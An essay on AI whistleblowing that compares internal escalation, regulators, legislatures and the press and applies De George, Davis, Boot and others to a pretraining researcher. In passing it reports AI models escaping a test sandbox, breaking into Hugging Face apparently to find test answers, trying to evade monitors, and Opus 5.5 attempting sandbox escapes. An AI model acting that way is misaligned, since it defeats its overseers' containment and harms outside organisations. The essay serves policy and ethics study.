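# Where to Take a Warning About AI Risk: Internal Escalation, Regulators, Legislatures and the Press

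## What an AI risk warning is and who can receive it

An AI risk warning is a statement that the development of artificial intelligence may cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Anybody can give one. If someone who works or used to work at the company concerned gives the warning to a person or body that may be able to act, it is also whistleblowing. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly studied whistleblowing in connection with fraud and corruption. The most relevant companies here are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Their employees can take a concern to a manager, a board, a regulator, a legislature or a newspaper, which differ greatly in what they can do with it.

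### What counts as whistleblowing

The textbook definition in Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* describes a whistleblower as a member of an organisation who passes on information about what they justifiably believe to be serious moral or legal wrongdoing, in order to stop it. They pass it to someone, inside or outside the organisation, whom they are not authorised to contact. The belief must be justified but need not be true, so a researcher who reports a skipped safety test on good evidence has still blown the whistle even if they turn out to be mistaken. A researcher who tells a line manager about a failed test has not, because that is part of the job.

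Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a narrower definition, under which only disclosure to an outside party counts, motive is irrelevant, and the act is necessarily disloyal. Jubb's wording, which LexisNexis' *Whistleblowing and the Rule of Law* reproduces, also requires the information to reach the public record. This definition would exclude two OpenAI employees who e-mailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), they wrote months before the company's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations.

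Jubb's definition is too narrow for someone deciding where to take a concern, because it excludes internal disclosure. Whistleblowing is better defined as a current or former member of an organisation disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. This definition covers the OpenAI e-mails. It also covers dangers that involve no wrongdoing, which the older definitions do not clearly cover. It leaves out the whistleblower's purpose, and probably should, since a regulator can check a test log whatever the sender's motive was. Purpose still matters to the insider, because a disclosure meant to prevent harm has to reach somebody who can prevent it.

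### Five kinds of concern

AI employees' concerns fall roughly into five categories: violations of the law, violations of a safety framework, false public statements, concealed incidents, and dangers that break no rule. The same facts can fall into several categories.

The simplest warning is that a company has broken the law. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a complaint that OpenAI employees filed under US securities law in July 2024. The employees alleged that the company made staff obtain consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive payments that Congress intended for whistleblowers. Under a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, companies may not prevent people from reporting possible violations to the SEC. The SEC could compare OpenAI's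 contracts with the rule without having to decide whether the company's models were dangerous.

A safety framework sets out a developer's public commitments on testing for severe risks and responding to them. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project said in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. An insider could have established which safeguards were running, but that would not have settled what the ambiguous wording required.

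Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy, at clear risk to others, without violating any existing law. California has since narrowed this gap with SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more must now publish a safety framework (Fortune, August 2026) and implement it (CalMatters bill digest).

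A company's false public statements give an insider another way to bring a warning under existing law. The employees who filed the 2024 complaint against OpenAI also used this approach, arguing that a company that fails to meet its public safety commitments has misled its investors and so committed securities fraud. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument would not cover a company that built something very dangerous but had made no safety commitments, because it would have misled nobody. The theory therefore applies most to the developers that make the most commitments.

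Concealed incidents became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. They found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to find the test answers. Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion, and OpenAI disclosed its role days later. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the episode, because the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this sort of evaluation. An employee who knew of a similar escape with no outside victim would have information that the law did not require the company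 to disclose.

A warning can also concern a danger that breaks no rule. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who described a debate inside both companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Their complaint was that the work itself was becoming too dangerous to continue as before, not that anyone had committed an offence.

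### Why danger without wrongdoing fits badly

Philosophers have usually understood whistleblowing as the exposure of corruption, fraud or abuse of power, according to Ceva and Bocchiola's *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019). Such cases normally involve a culprit and an act that has already happened, but a risk warning may involve neither. It is a forecast, and people who have read the same test results can disagree about it in good faith, as the employees in Mills's account did. An investigator cannot establish whether the next model will escape control the way they could establish whether somebody forged an invoice.

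AI is also unusual in that a company's leaders may already agree with the warning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the head of alignment research at Anthropic have both spoken publicly about the risks. An insider who says only that advanced AI is dangerous therefore adds little to what these leaders have already said. It is more useful to disclose something specific, such as a test result, a missing safeguard, or a decision to go ahead despite either.

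Ethical theory accommodates such warnings more easily than the definitions suggest, and more easily than the law does. The view that Oxford University Press calls harm-preventing holds that whistleblowing is justified if it starts a chain of events that prevents serious harm. The business ethicist Richard De George based his conditions for going outside a company on harm to the public rather than on lawbreaking.

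In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a hypothetical company that trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine internal evaluation finds that users who get past the model's safeguards can have it plan and carry out cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee confidentially reports the results to a government agency. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law, so they doubt that the employee would have any recourse if fired.

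SB 53 came into force after they wrote, and it protects some reports of danger, but only if the danger is catastrophic. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts that threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The hypothetical attacks would not meet it unless the infrastructure failures also hurt people on a large scale.

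Some US laws already protect people who warn of danger itself. They cover federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public and railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. A bill before Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would apply the federal employees' standard to AI companies. Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative future harm would probably still be unprotected. They consider this limit reasonable because a very broad law might let disgruntled staff hand trade secrets to competitors. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst quoted in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, said that a law about public health might cover some catastrophes but would less clearly cover other risks, such as those from AI systems that are very good at persuasion.

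The limit has a drawback, because a warning is most useful before a company has committed to a release, which is also when there is the least evidence and the harm looks most speculative.

One response is to look for a more ordinary violation in the same facts. The company in the hypothetical case lied about its test results, so the employee could report a false statement instead of a dangerous model. This may bring better protection and a more attentive recipient, but it also changes the subject of the investigation. A securities regulator will ask whether the company misled investors, and could answer that without considering whether the model should be on the market.

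### The recipients

Wilson and colleagues distinguish three levels of recipient: the employer, government bodies, and the public, which includes the press. Anyone inside the company is an internal channel and anyone outside it an external one. In rough order of distance from the company, the main recipients are these:

- A manager can change how a test runs, delay a piece of work, or carry the concern to whoever decides on a release.
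- A company hotline or anonymous reporting system can start an internal inquiry, and may keep the reporter's name from the people it concerns.
- A board, or a safety committee or trust with authority of its own, can overrule executives and stop a release, as far as the company's governing documents allow.
- A government AI safety institute can test a model and advise ministers or officials, usually without power to give the company orders.
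- A regulator or state law officer can investigate and penalise; in California the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes.
- A legislature can question executives and change the law.
- A journalist can check the account against other sources and publish it.
- The public, which an insider can address directly through an open letter or a post, can change what politicians, customers and investors will tolerate.

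The company itself can stop a release the fastest. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models while it investigated their behaviour. But a company may be unwilling to stop. According to The Straits Times, when the two OpenAI employees sent their e-mails, executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

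Outside the company, the choice of recipient depends more on the kind of concern. A regulator enforces existing rules, so it suits reports of a broken law or a false statement, but it may have little to offer someone who reports a danger that no rule covers. The *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI employees, similarly says that an agency with power to act on a disclosure is as important as protection for the person who makes it. A legislature can supply the missing rule, though slowly. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US House of Representatives, sought to add language on containing AI models to a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act.

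### What developers know and outsiders do not

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, and nearly all of it about models they have not released, though any of the external recipients could in principle find out about a danger without an insider's help. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most public information about developers' practices comes from the developers' own disclosures, whether voluntary or required. In a 2024 index they cite, 14 developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they do to reduce them.

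The gap is wider for unreleased models. Mills's September report put the number of incidents under investigation by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers in the tens of thousands, including sandbox escapes and attempts to get around monitors. Many were not public. Some of the incidents came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had no known real-world victim. Still, the figure reached the public through unnamed sources. KQED noted after the July break-in that only OpenAI and Anthropic had ever disclosed a containment failure, and that other developers' silence did not show that they had had none.

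Outsiders do learn of some problems. Hugging Face caught the intrusion by itself, and Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of adversarial tests. But a victim learns of a failure only after it happens, and a company's report covers only what the company chose to measure and publish. Transformer argues that the public and regulators can probably learn only from insiders whether a developer is applying its voluntary safety standards, and that insiders are vital for spotting dangers from models used only inside the company.

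A single insider may see only part of a problem. Wilson and colleagues describe whistleblowers at the aircraft maker Boeing who had each observed safety hazards but did not know of one another, so none could show how far the company's negligence went. A researcher at an AI company could easily have good evidence about one evaluation but know little about what another team has found or fixed.

Insiders also have a financial reason to keep quiet. AI companies pay a large part of their staff's compensation in equity (shares or rights to shares). Equity normally vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over several years of service. Vested equity is therefore pay the employee has already earned, but it is hard to sell at a private company, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees often depend on the company to arrange a sale. Anthropic has since gone public, which should make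 its staff less dependent on the company once they are free to sell.

In 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid a person to criticise a current or former employer. Employees who refused stood to lose their vested equity. Bullock and Arnold note that the terms would have barred criticism indefinitely, even if it was based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. After news coverage of the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them.

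## Ethical conditions for going outside the company

The best-known conditions for taking a safety concern outside a company come from Richard De George, who worked them out in a 1981 paper on the Ford Pinto. Ford sold this small car in the 1970s with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture it. On 10 August 1978, such a collision killed three teenagers in Indiana. The state prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980. Ford's engineers had seen the tank fail in crash tests before the car went on sale. De George asked whether they should have told the public once Ford had decided to sell the car anyway.

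### De George's five conditions

De George distinguished what an engineer may do from what an engineer must do. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the original wording, which De George offered as a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations. They may go public with information about a product's safety if:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
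2. They have made their concerns known to their superiors.
3. Having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels available inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and that company policy is wrong.
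5. There is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

Employees owe their company some loyalty, but if the harm is great enough, a duty to prevent it can outweigh that loyalty and permit them to go outside the company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, De George made the duty to speak depend on the chance of success and on the consequences for the whistleblower, because people need not make huge personal sacrifices to promote others' interests. The sacrifice can be large, as when Tyler Shultz reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator and the dispute with its lawyers cost him and his family hundreds of thousands of dollars.

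TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a later, looser version of the conditions. It covers harm from a company's policies as well as its products. Employees need to try internal procedures only as far as is reasonable, given the danger to others and their own safety. They also need only good reason to believe that going public will probably work without unreasonable drawbacks, rather than strong evidence that it will work.

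People who cite De George sometimes overlook his distinction between permission and duty. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024) lists all five of his conditions as conditions of permission, which would bar an engineer without documents from going public at all. De George wrote that employees may speak *if* they meet the first three, which does not rule out another justification for someone who has not met them. The version in The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* is stricter, but even it describes going public without first telling a supervisor only as "not clearly justifiable".

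### A researcher who sees no misconduct

A researcher can come to believe that an AI company's whole project is too dangerous without having seen any misconduct there. The researcher might work on pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast quantity of text before the developer refines it into a product. The company might obey the law, follow its safety framework and report its test results honestly. Its leaders might say openly that AI could be catastrophic but continue because they think they can manage the risk. This is close to the position of the OpenAI and Anthropic insiders who, as Mills reported, want their companies to stop training new models.

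Under De George's conditions, this researcher may go public once they have taken the concern as far as the board. Nobody needs to have done anything wrong, just as Ford's engineers would not have needed to show that the Pinto broke a rule. The harm is certainly serious if the researcher is right. De George wrote of harm that a product *will* do, but it makes more sense to read this as covering serious risk, including the predicted risk from a model that does not exist yet. Most Pintos never caught fire, and a condition that required certainty would rule out nearly every safety warning.

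However, the researcher probably has no duty to go public. Such a duty would require documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer that the company's policy is wrong, and well-informed people disagree about that after reading the same test results. One person's disclosure also seems unlikely to prevent the harm. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Whistleblowing: What Have We Learned Since the Challenger?* points out that whistleblowing assumes someone with authority will see why the disclosure matters and respond. If the training run is lawful, there may be no such person outside the company, and rivals could continue even if one developer stopped.

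De George's standard for when going public is permissible looks too lenient for AI. He requires documented evidence only for a duty to go public, so a researcher with little more than a strong hunch could do so after exhausting internal channels. That matters less for a car, because anyone who doubted an engineer's claim about the Pinto could buy one and crash-test it, while outsiders cannot run their own tests on an unreleased model.

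### Davis's paradoxes and the complicity theory

The philosopher Michael Davis thought that De George's approach, which he called the standard theory, did not fit what we know about actual whistleblowers. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) called this mismatch a "paradox" and took many of his illustrations from the *Challenger* disaster. The night before the shuttle's launch in January 1986, the contractor Morton Thiokol presented its engineers' conclusion that the shuttle should not fly below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. *Engineering practice and engineering ethics* recounts how managers at two NASA centres challenged the analysis. The launch went ahead and seven astronauts died. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, later testified about these events to a presidential commission.

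Davis described three paradoxes:

- **Burden.** The standard theory derives the duty to blow the whistle from a duty to prevent serious harm when one can do so at little cost. LLRX, a legal research site, accordingly describes whistleblowing that meets all five conditions as "minimally decent Samaritanism", the least that one could expect of a bystander. But whistleblowers usually pay a high price, so the theory would hardly ever give them a duty.
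- **Missing harm.** Many whistleblowers reveal a wrong when there is no serious harm left to prevent. Boisjoly's testimony could not save the astronauts. It did help to keep a false account out of the historical record, and one could call a false record a harm, but then "harm" means little more than "moral wrong".
- **Failure.** Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about and often have little reason to expect that they will. De George's final condition would therefore release most of them from any duty.

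The paradoxes of burden and failure count only against De George's account of duty, because his conditions for permission do not mention personal sacrifice or success. A defender of his account could also accept that whistleblowers rarely have a duty and say that most of them do more than morality requires. The paradox of missing harm is more serious, since his conditions for permission also depend on there being harm to prevent.

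Davis proposed to base the duty on complicity instead. On his theory, a voluntary member of a legitimate organisation must reveal what they have learned through their work if they believe that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak publicly. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The employee does not have to show that anybody will suffer harm or that disclosure will help because, as Jing (2024) explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, complicity is on this view wrong in itself, whatever the consequences of the wrongdoing.

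Davis's theory explains Boisjoly's case well, because his silence would have helped a misleading account to stand. But many people find it hard to accept that the theory would exclude Jeffrey Wigand, formerly of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who revealed US surveillance programmes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both fall outside it because it covers only current insiders.

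Whether Davis's theory gives the pretraining researcher a reason to disclose anything depends mostly on what counts as wrongdoing. If the researcher thinks the company's leaders have made an honest mistake about the size of the risk, there may be no wrongdoing to be complicit in, and the theory then gives no reason to disclose. The researcher might instead think it seriously wrong to expose everyone to a risk of death without their consent, however honest the company is. If that view is right, the theory could impose a duty to speak even though speaking would probably achieve nothing. The duty would weigh more on this researcher than on most colleagues, because pretraining contributes directly to what the model can do.

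Even then, it is unclear what disclosure would accomplish on Davis's terms. A researcher who publishes a warning and then returns to pretraining contributes as much to the project as before. Boisjoly could end his complicity in a misleading account by giving a true one, but this company has hidden nothing that the researcher could reveal. Complicity therefore gives the researcher a stronger reason to stop doing the work than to disclose information about it.

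### Disclosure in the public interest

Davis and De George both based their theories on employees in engineering firms. Two more recent theories are based on disclosures of government secrets, which are usually illegal and can endanger lives, so their conditions are stricter, especially about evidence.

Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* (2017) sets three conditions for disclosure. The first is that a disclosure must meet standards of communication: it should be as informative as possible for its audience, contain nothing the whistleblower knows to be false, and make no claim without adequate evidence. Unlike De George, Kumar and Santoro require evidence before anyone may speak at all.

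Their second condition concerns intent, which they suggest judging with a "harm test". The whistleblower passes if the personal harm they risk outweighs the personal advantage they can expect, so even someone with mixed or blameworthy motives can pass. The test is easiest to apply when the stakes are financial. A researcher who gives up valuable equity to speak would pass easily, while one about to start a rival company might not. Kumar and Santoro accept that the test is insufficient, since a person can take a great risk for a disclosure that does no good.

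The remaining condition is that the disclosure serve the public interest. For Kumar and Santoro, it does so if the public would presumably want the information because it reveals an injustice or a violation of civil or political rights that some people have suffered unknowingly. They hold that disclosure becomes a duty if only the potential whistleblower has such information.

The pretraining researcher could satisfy the conditions on communication and intent by presenting the warning as a forecast, supporting it with test results, and accepting a financial loss. The public-interest condition is harder to meet because the researcher knows of no violated right. They could argue that imposing a grave risk on people is an injustice, but the company's leaders discuss that risk in public, so people can already know about it in general terms. Particular results from an unreleased model might meet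 the condition, but a general judgement that the project is too dangerous probably would not. However, Kumar and Santoro do not present their account as a complete list of what can justify a disclosure.

Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, complained that laws and philosophers keep appealing to the public interest without defining it. On his "civic" account, the public interest consists of the conditions everyone needs to form and pursue their own plans, such as the rule of law, human rights and clean water. Some of these conditions are more fundamental than others, which helps to settle conflicts between them. Boot gave great weight to security because people have to be alive and healthy to pursue anything else. He rejected defining the public interest as whatever benefits a majority, because a majority's interests can conflict with the public's,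 or as whatever a democratic procedure produces, because citizens can deliberate badly.

Boot used this account to design a criminal defence for people who give classified documents to the media. It has three parts:

- The whistleblower must believe, and a reasonable person would have to agree, that the information shows grave government wrongdoing and that releasing it would do the public interest more good than harm. Without this there is no defence.
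- Public disclosure should be a last resort.
- The whistleblower should minimise the harm it does, for example by working with experienced journalists who publish only what is necessary to reveal the wrongdoing.

A whistleblower who fails either of the last two conditions would probably get a lighter sentence instead of a full defence. Whistleblowers don't need pure motives. Boot points out that disclosing Watergate was in the public interest even if resentment over a missed promotion played a part.

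Boot's account of the public interest supports the researcher more strongly than any other theory here, since an AI catastrophe would threaten the most fundamental condition on his list. His defence would still not cover them, because it requires evidence of grave wrongdoing. The defence is written for governments, but a version adapted to companies would presumably keep this requirement. Boot therefore gives a strong reason to think the information matters to the public, but does not permit the researcher to release it. That restriction may be sensible for military secrets, where the defence excuses a crime, but it is less obviously right for a company's secrets, which no elected official decided to protect.

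This difference matters because much of the suspicion of government whistleblowers comes from democratic theory. Candice Delmas, who argues that government whistleblowing is wrong on its face but sometimes justified, calls it political vigilantism because one person overrides officials whom the citizens chose. The pretraining researcher overrides only an employer, and could even argue that the company is the one making a public decision on its own authority. Kumar and Santoro similarly argue that leakers appeal to citizens' judgement instead of replacing it.

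The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that leakers rarely know the full context of a decision or the consequences of revealing it, an objection that applies to companies as well as governments. Kumar and Santoro reply that the same is true of every choice under uncertainty, and that a person with evidence of a crime or a gross violation of a right may still have reason enough to act. This reply works well for someone with such evidence but helps the pretraining researcher much less, because the case for stopping depends on an overall judgement of risk, which a colleague's unpublished work on safeguards could change.

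### Whistleblowing as part of the job

All the theories so far treat whistleblowing as an exceptional act by an individual. Ceva and Bocchiola call these "extrema ratio" (last resort) views and contrast them with "deontic" views, which treat it as an ordinary duty. They defend a deontic view in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*. They argue that people have a duty to report wrongdoing as part of their organisation's practices of accountability, but that individual dissent can be praiseworthy and is never a duty.

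In the reasoning Jing sets out, an organisation is a system of connected roles that works only if people perform their roles properly. When one person abuses a role, the whole organisation malfunctions. Everyone else in the organisation therefore has a duty to help correct the failure, and the organisation should have regular procedures for doing so. Ceva and Mokrosinska (2020) extend these duties of answerability to relations between the institutions of a well-ordered society, and ask where the news media belong among those institutions.

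On this view, the pretraining researcher has no duty to blow the whistle, because nobody at the company has failed in their role. The engineers train models, the safety staff test them and the executives make the decisions. The researcher objects to what the organisation does when it works as intended. Breaking a commitment to halt under certain conditions would be a reportable failure, but the example excludes that. The researcher's objection is therefore dissent, which Ceva and Bocchiola can admire without treating it as a duty.

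Two criticisms make their view harder to rely on at an AI company. Jing argues that it assumes a transparent organisation that already works well, in which wrongdoing is occasional. In an organisation that is secretive by nature, such as an intelligence agency, the procedures for correcting itself may not work. Frontier developers are less secretive, but they keep their strongest models and many incidents private. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* (2023), which responds to a related theory of Ceva's, contends that whistleblowing should remain a last resort, and that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist unjust practices and so in their responsibility for them. A pretraining researcher, for example, has much less say than the chief executive over whether to train a model.

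The researcher might appeal to conscience instead. Jing describes the view of the legal scholars Richard Haigh and Peter Bowal, who ground whistleblowing in the freedom to act on one's own moral judgement. This view would permit the researcher's disclosure even if there had been no misconduct. But it would also permit a colleague to leak the company's methods to speed up the field, if the colleague sincerely believed that the company's caution was causing deaths. A sincere conviction about AI risk therefore needs support from something other than its sincerity. Jing's own objection, drawn from Michel Foucault, is that social power shapes people's consciences, so people who follow theirs may be less independent than they feel.

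### Exhaustion and loyalty

The condition that an employee try internal channels before going outside has drawn the most direct criticism. The philosopher Gene James, whose broad definition of whistleblowing in *Whistleblowing: Its Nature and Justification* (1980) includes exposing "socially harmful" activities, thought De George was wrong to require employees, as a general rule, to exhaust internal channels first. An employee who works up through the hierarchy reveals who they are to people who can punish them. Those people may be responsible for the problem and can use the warning to hide it while the harm continues.

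Other versions of the condition allow for much of this. The philosopher Sissela Bok held that whistleblowing must be a last alternative because of its destructive side effects. But in a passage that Kumar and Santoro quote, she allowed employees to reject the usual channels if those channels do not apply to the problem, if there is no time to use them, or if the institution is so corrupt or coercive that it would silence the person. Boot likewise lets whistleblowers go straight to the public if they reasonably believe that other routes would be useless, would lead to reprisals or the destruction of evidence, or would take too long to avert an imminent threat to life.

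The traditional argument for keeping the condition is that employees owe their company loyalty, so they should give it a chance to put things right before they damage it. The economist Albert Hirschman similarly thought that loyalty leads people to complain before they leave. Philosophers disagree about whether employees owe this loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Juan Elegido, who defends a duty of loyalty that other duties can outweigh, with Ronald Duska, who sees employment as an exchange of money for labour that creates no such duty. Robert Larmer argues that whistleblowing is compatible with loyalty, and Wim Vandekerckhove and Ronald Commers hold that it is compatible with loyalty to a company's stated vision and objectives.

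This last idea suits AI companies unusually well, because several of them say they exist to make AI safe or beneficial. A researcher could claim to be more loyal to that purpose than the executives are. But loyalty to the mission does not settle who is right, because the executives could sincerely make the same claim. Many of them think it is safer to have a careful developer at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones.

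A better argument for exhausting internal channels first does not depend on loyalty. Boot describes internal reporting as a first test of the information, in which colleagues can check whether it is authentic, whether it shows what the employee thinks it shows, and whether disclosure would be worth the harm it might do. This test is especially important for the pretraining researcher, who is relying on a forecast and sees only part of the company's work. Somebody on the safety team may know of a result that makes the danger look smaller or larger.

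James's objections are also weaker here than in a case of fraud, because there is no culprit to alert and no incriminating record to destroy, though a manager could still punish the researcher for being difficult. So the researcher has less excuse than most whistleblowers for skipping the internal step. That step may also be quick. If the board already accepts that the danger is real and has decided to go ahead, the researcher can meet De George's condition by putting the case to the board and hearing its answer, since a further meeting would not change the outcome.

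## Judging exhaustion and proportionality in AI cases

Going outside a company requires proportionality as well as exhaustion. A disclosure should reveal no more, and reach no further, than the danger warrants. These two conditions don't determine whom an employee at an AI company should approach, how long they should wait for a reply or which documents they should leave out. Those decisions depend on the company, the danger and, above all, how much time is left.

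### What counts as having tried

Exhaustion means raising the concern with the people who have the power to fix the problem. The head of a testing team can usually rerun an evaluation but may be unable to delay a release. An objection to the company's whole strategy has to go to the chief executive or the board. Complaints to colleagues without authority don't count, however many there are. An employee who has put the case to whoever decides doesn't also need to raise it with every manager in between.

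Some reporting channels receive concerns but have no power to act on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Microsoft at 75% for its speak-up culture, citing the company's statement that staff can report concerns about its safety framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation. Before relying on such a channel, an employee would want to know whether the person who reads the report can stop a release or only pass the report on.

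The recipient also has to understand the warning. A manager who hears that someone has "some concerns about the evals" may take it for a passing worry. A clear report states the danger, the evidence, the action the employee wants and its deadline. OpenAI's executives in effect refused when they answered the e-mails about monitoring by saying that the tests had to move as fast as possible.

It is harder to settle how long the company may take, but US securities regulation offers one benchmark. The SEC pays awards to whistleblowers, but section 240.21F-4 of the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, restricts awards for compliance and audit staff, and for directors and officers who learned of a violation through their position. They can generally qualify 120 days after telling a supervisor, the audit committee or the chief legal or compliance officer. They need not wait if they reasonably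 believe the company is about to cause substantial financial injury or is impeding an investigation.

This rule is about money, so it does not oblige an AI researcher to wait four months. Its combination of a fixed wait and exceptions for urgency and obstruction would suit AI cases well, but 120 days would often be too long. Waiting matters less for false accounts, which will still be false after four months, than for a model that might be on the market by then.

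It makes sense to set the deadline for an internal response by working backwards from the last date on which an outsider could still act. Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June, and a regulator would need a month to read the evidence and respond. The company then has until 1 May to deal with the warning, and a promise to look into it after the launch amounts to a refusal. The company's conduct in the meantime matters too. Under the UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, whether a wider disclosure is reasonable depends partly on what the employer has done, or might reasonably have done, about an earlier report. A company that has ordered new tests deserves more time than one that has only acknowledged the report.

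Finally, the recipient may be the person the employee is complaining about. A chief executive who told staff to skip a safety test is badly placed to judge whether that was wrong. Kumar and Santoro describe someone who reports a corruption ring to an internal committee that lacks independence or is complicit, and so runs an unreasonable risk of retaliation for no result. But one compromised recipient is a reason to go around that person, perhaps to the board. It justifies reporting outside the company only if nobody independent remains inside.

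Suspicion of a recipient's motives is not enough to show that the recipient is captured. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, but executives at almost any company have a financial interest in releasing products. Evidence that they had suppressed a test result or kept a report from the board would be much stronger. A board that has listened to a warning and disagreed is not captured, but the employee has then exhausted that channel.

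### When a person may go outside first

Bok's and Boot's exceptions to exhaustion cover cases where harm is imminent, evidence is likely to be destroyed, reprisal is likely, or the body that should receive the warning is captured or doesn't exist. *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), a set of standards for the disclosure of government information, recognises versions of all four, and the EU's whistleblower directive contains similar exceptions for public disclosure. A reasonable belief that evidence would disappear or that someone would suffer retaliation is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong.

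An exception may justify going to a regulator but not to the newspapers. The Global Principles would let public employees approach an independent oversight body without first reporting internally, but set stricter conditions for disclosure to the public. Under the UK's 1998 Act, likely destruction of evidence excuses a wider disclosure only if the government has not designated anyone to receive reports on the matter. If it has, the worker could presumably take the evidence there. Someone who relies on an exception may also lose legal protection because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, whistleblower laws tend to require people to follow set reporting procedures.

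Santa Clara University's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector* quotes William Black, a former US financial regulator, who advised public employees to try the responsible oversight bodies first unless the threat to public safety was imminent. For AI, a better test is whether the last chance to prevent the harm is imminent, because a catastrophe might be years away while the decision that makes it likely is due next week.

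Destruction of evidence is a smaller worry if the evidence is a model's behaviour, since anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. It is more serious if the concern is what people knew, because messages and draft reports are easier to lose.

Retaliation is common enough to take seriously. *Caught Between Conscience & Career*, a guide for whistleblowers by Devine, Jones and colleagues, cites a survey in which 72% of private-sector employees who suffered retaliation said it came within three weeks of their report. An AI researcher who loses access to the company's systems that quickly may be unable to document the danger for anyone else. But the guide also reports that about 30% of US government employees fear retaliation for reporting wrongdoing. If a general fear were enough, the exception would apply to many of the cases the rule is meant to cover. The employee should have a more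 specific reason to fear retaliation, such as a threat or the mistreatment of a colleague who raised the same issue.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted a further exception, which could matter a great deal for AI, in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, had given a journalist 14 tax returns of multinational companies and two covering letters. The tax practices were legal and preparing the returns was part of PwC's normal business, so Halet had no wrongdoing to ask superiors to stop. The court concluded that only an external report was likely to be effective, and that going straight to the media could be acceptable.

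On this reasoning, a researcher who objects to a company's lawful training of ever more powerful models might not need to report internally. That seems right if the researcher wants the company to close, since no manager is likely to agree, but not if the request is smaller. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, and an employee might obtain that sort of change by raising concerns internally.

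### An illustrative model of delay

A simple model can show when reporting internally first is a mistake. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Set the value of averting the harm at 1, and let:

- *p* be the chance that an internal report works;
- *e* be the chance that an external report works if the employee makes it now;
- *f* be the chance that an external report works after the internal attempt has failed;
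- *c* be the cost of external disclosure, as a fraction of the harm it could avert.

Going outside immediately is worth *e* − *c*. An employee who reports internally first has a chance *p* of success without paying the external cost, and otherwise goes outside later, which is worth *f* − *c*. Internal first is therefore better when:

*p* + (1 − *p*)(*f* − *c*) > *e* − *c*

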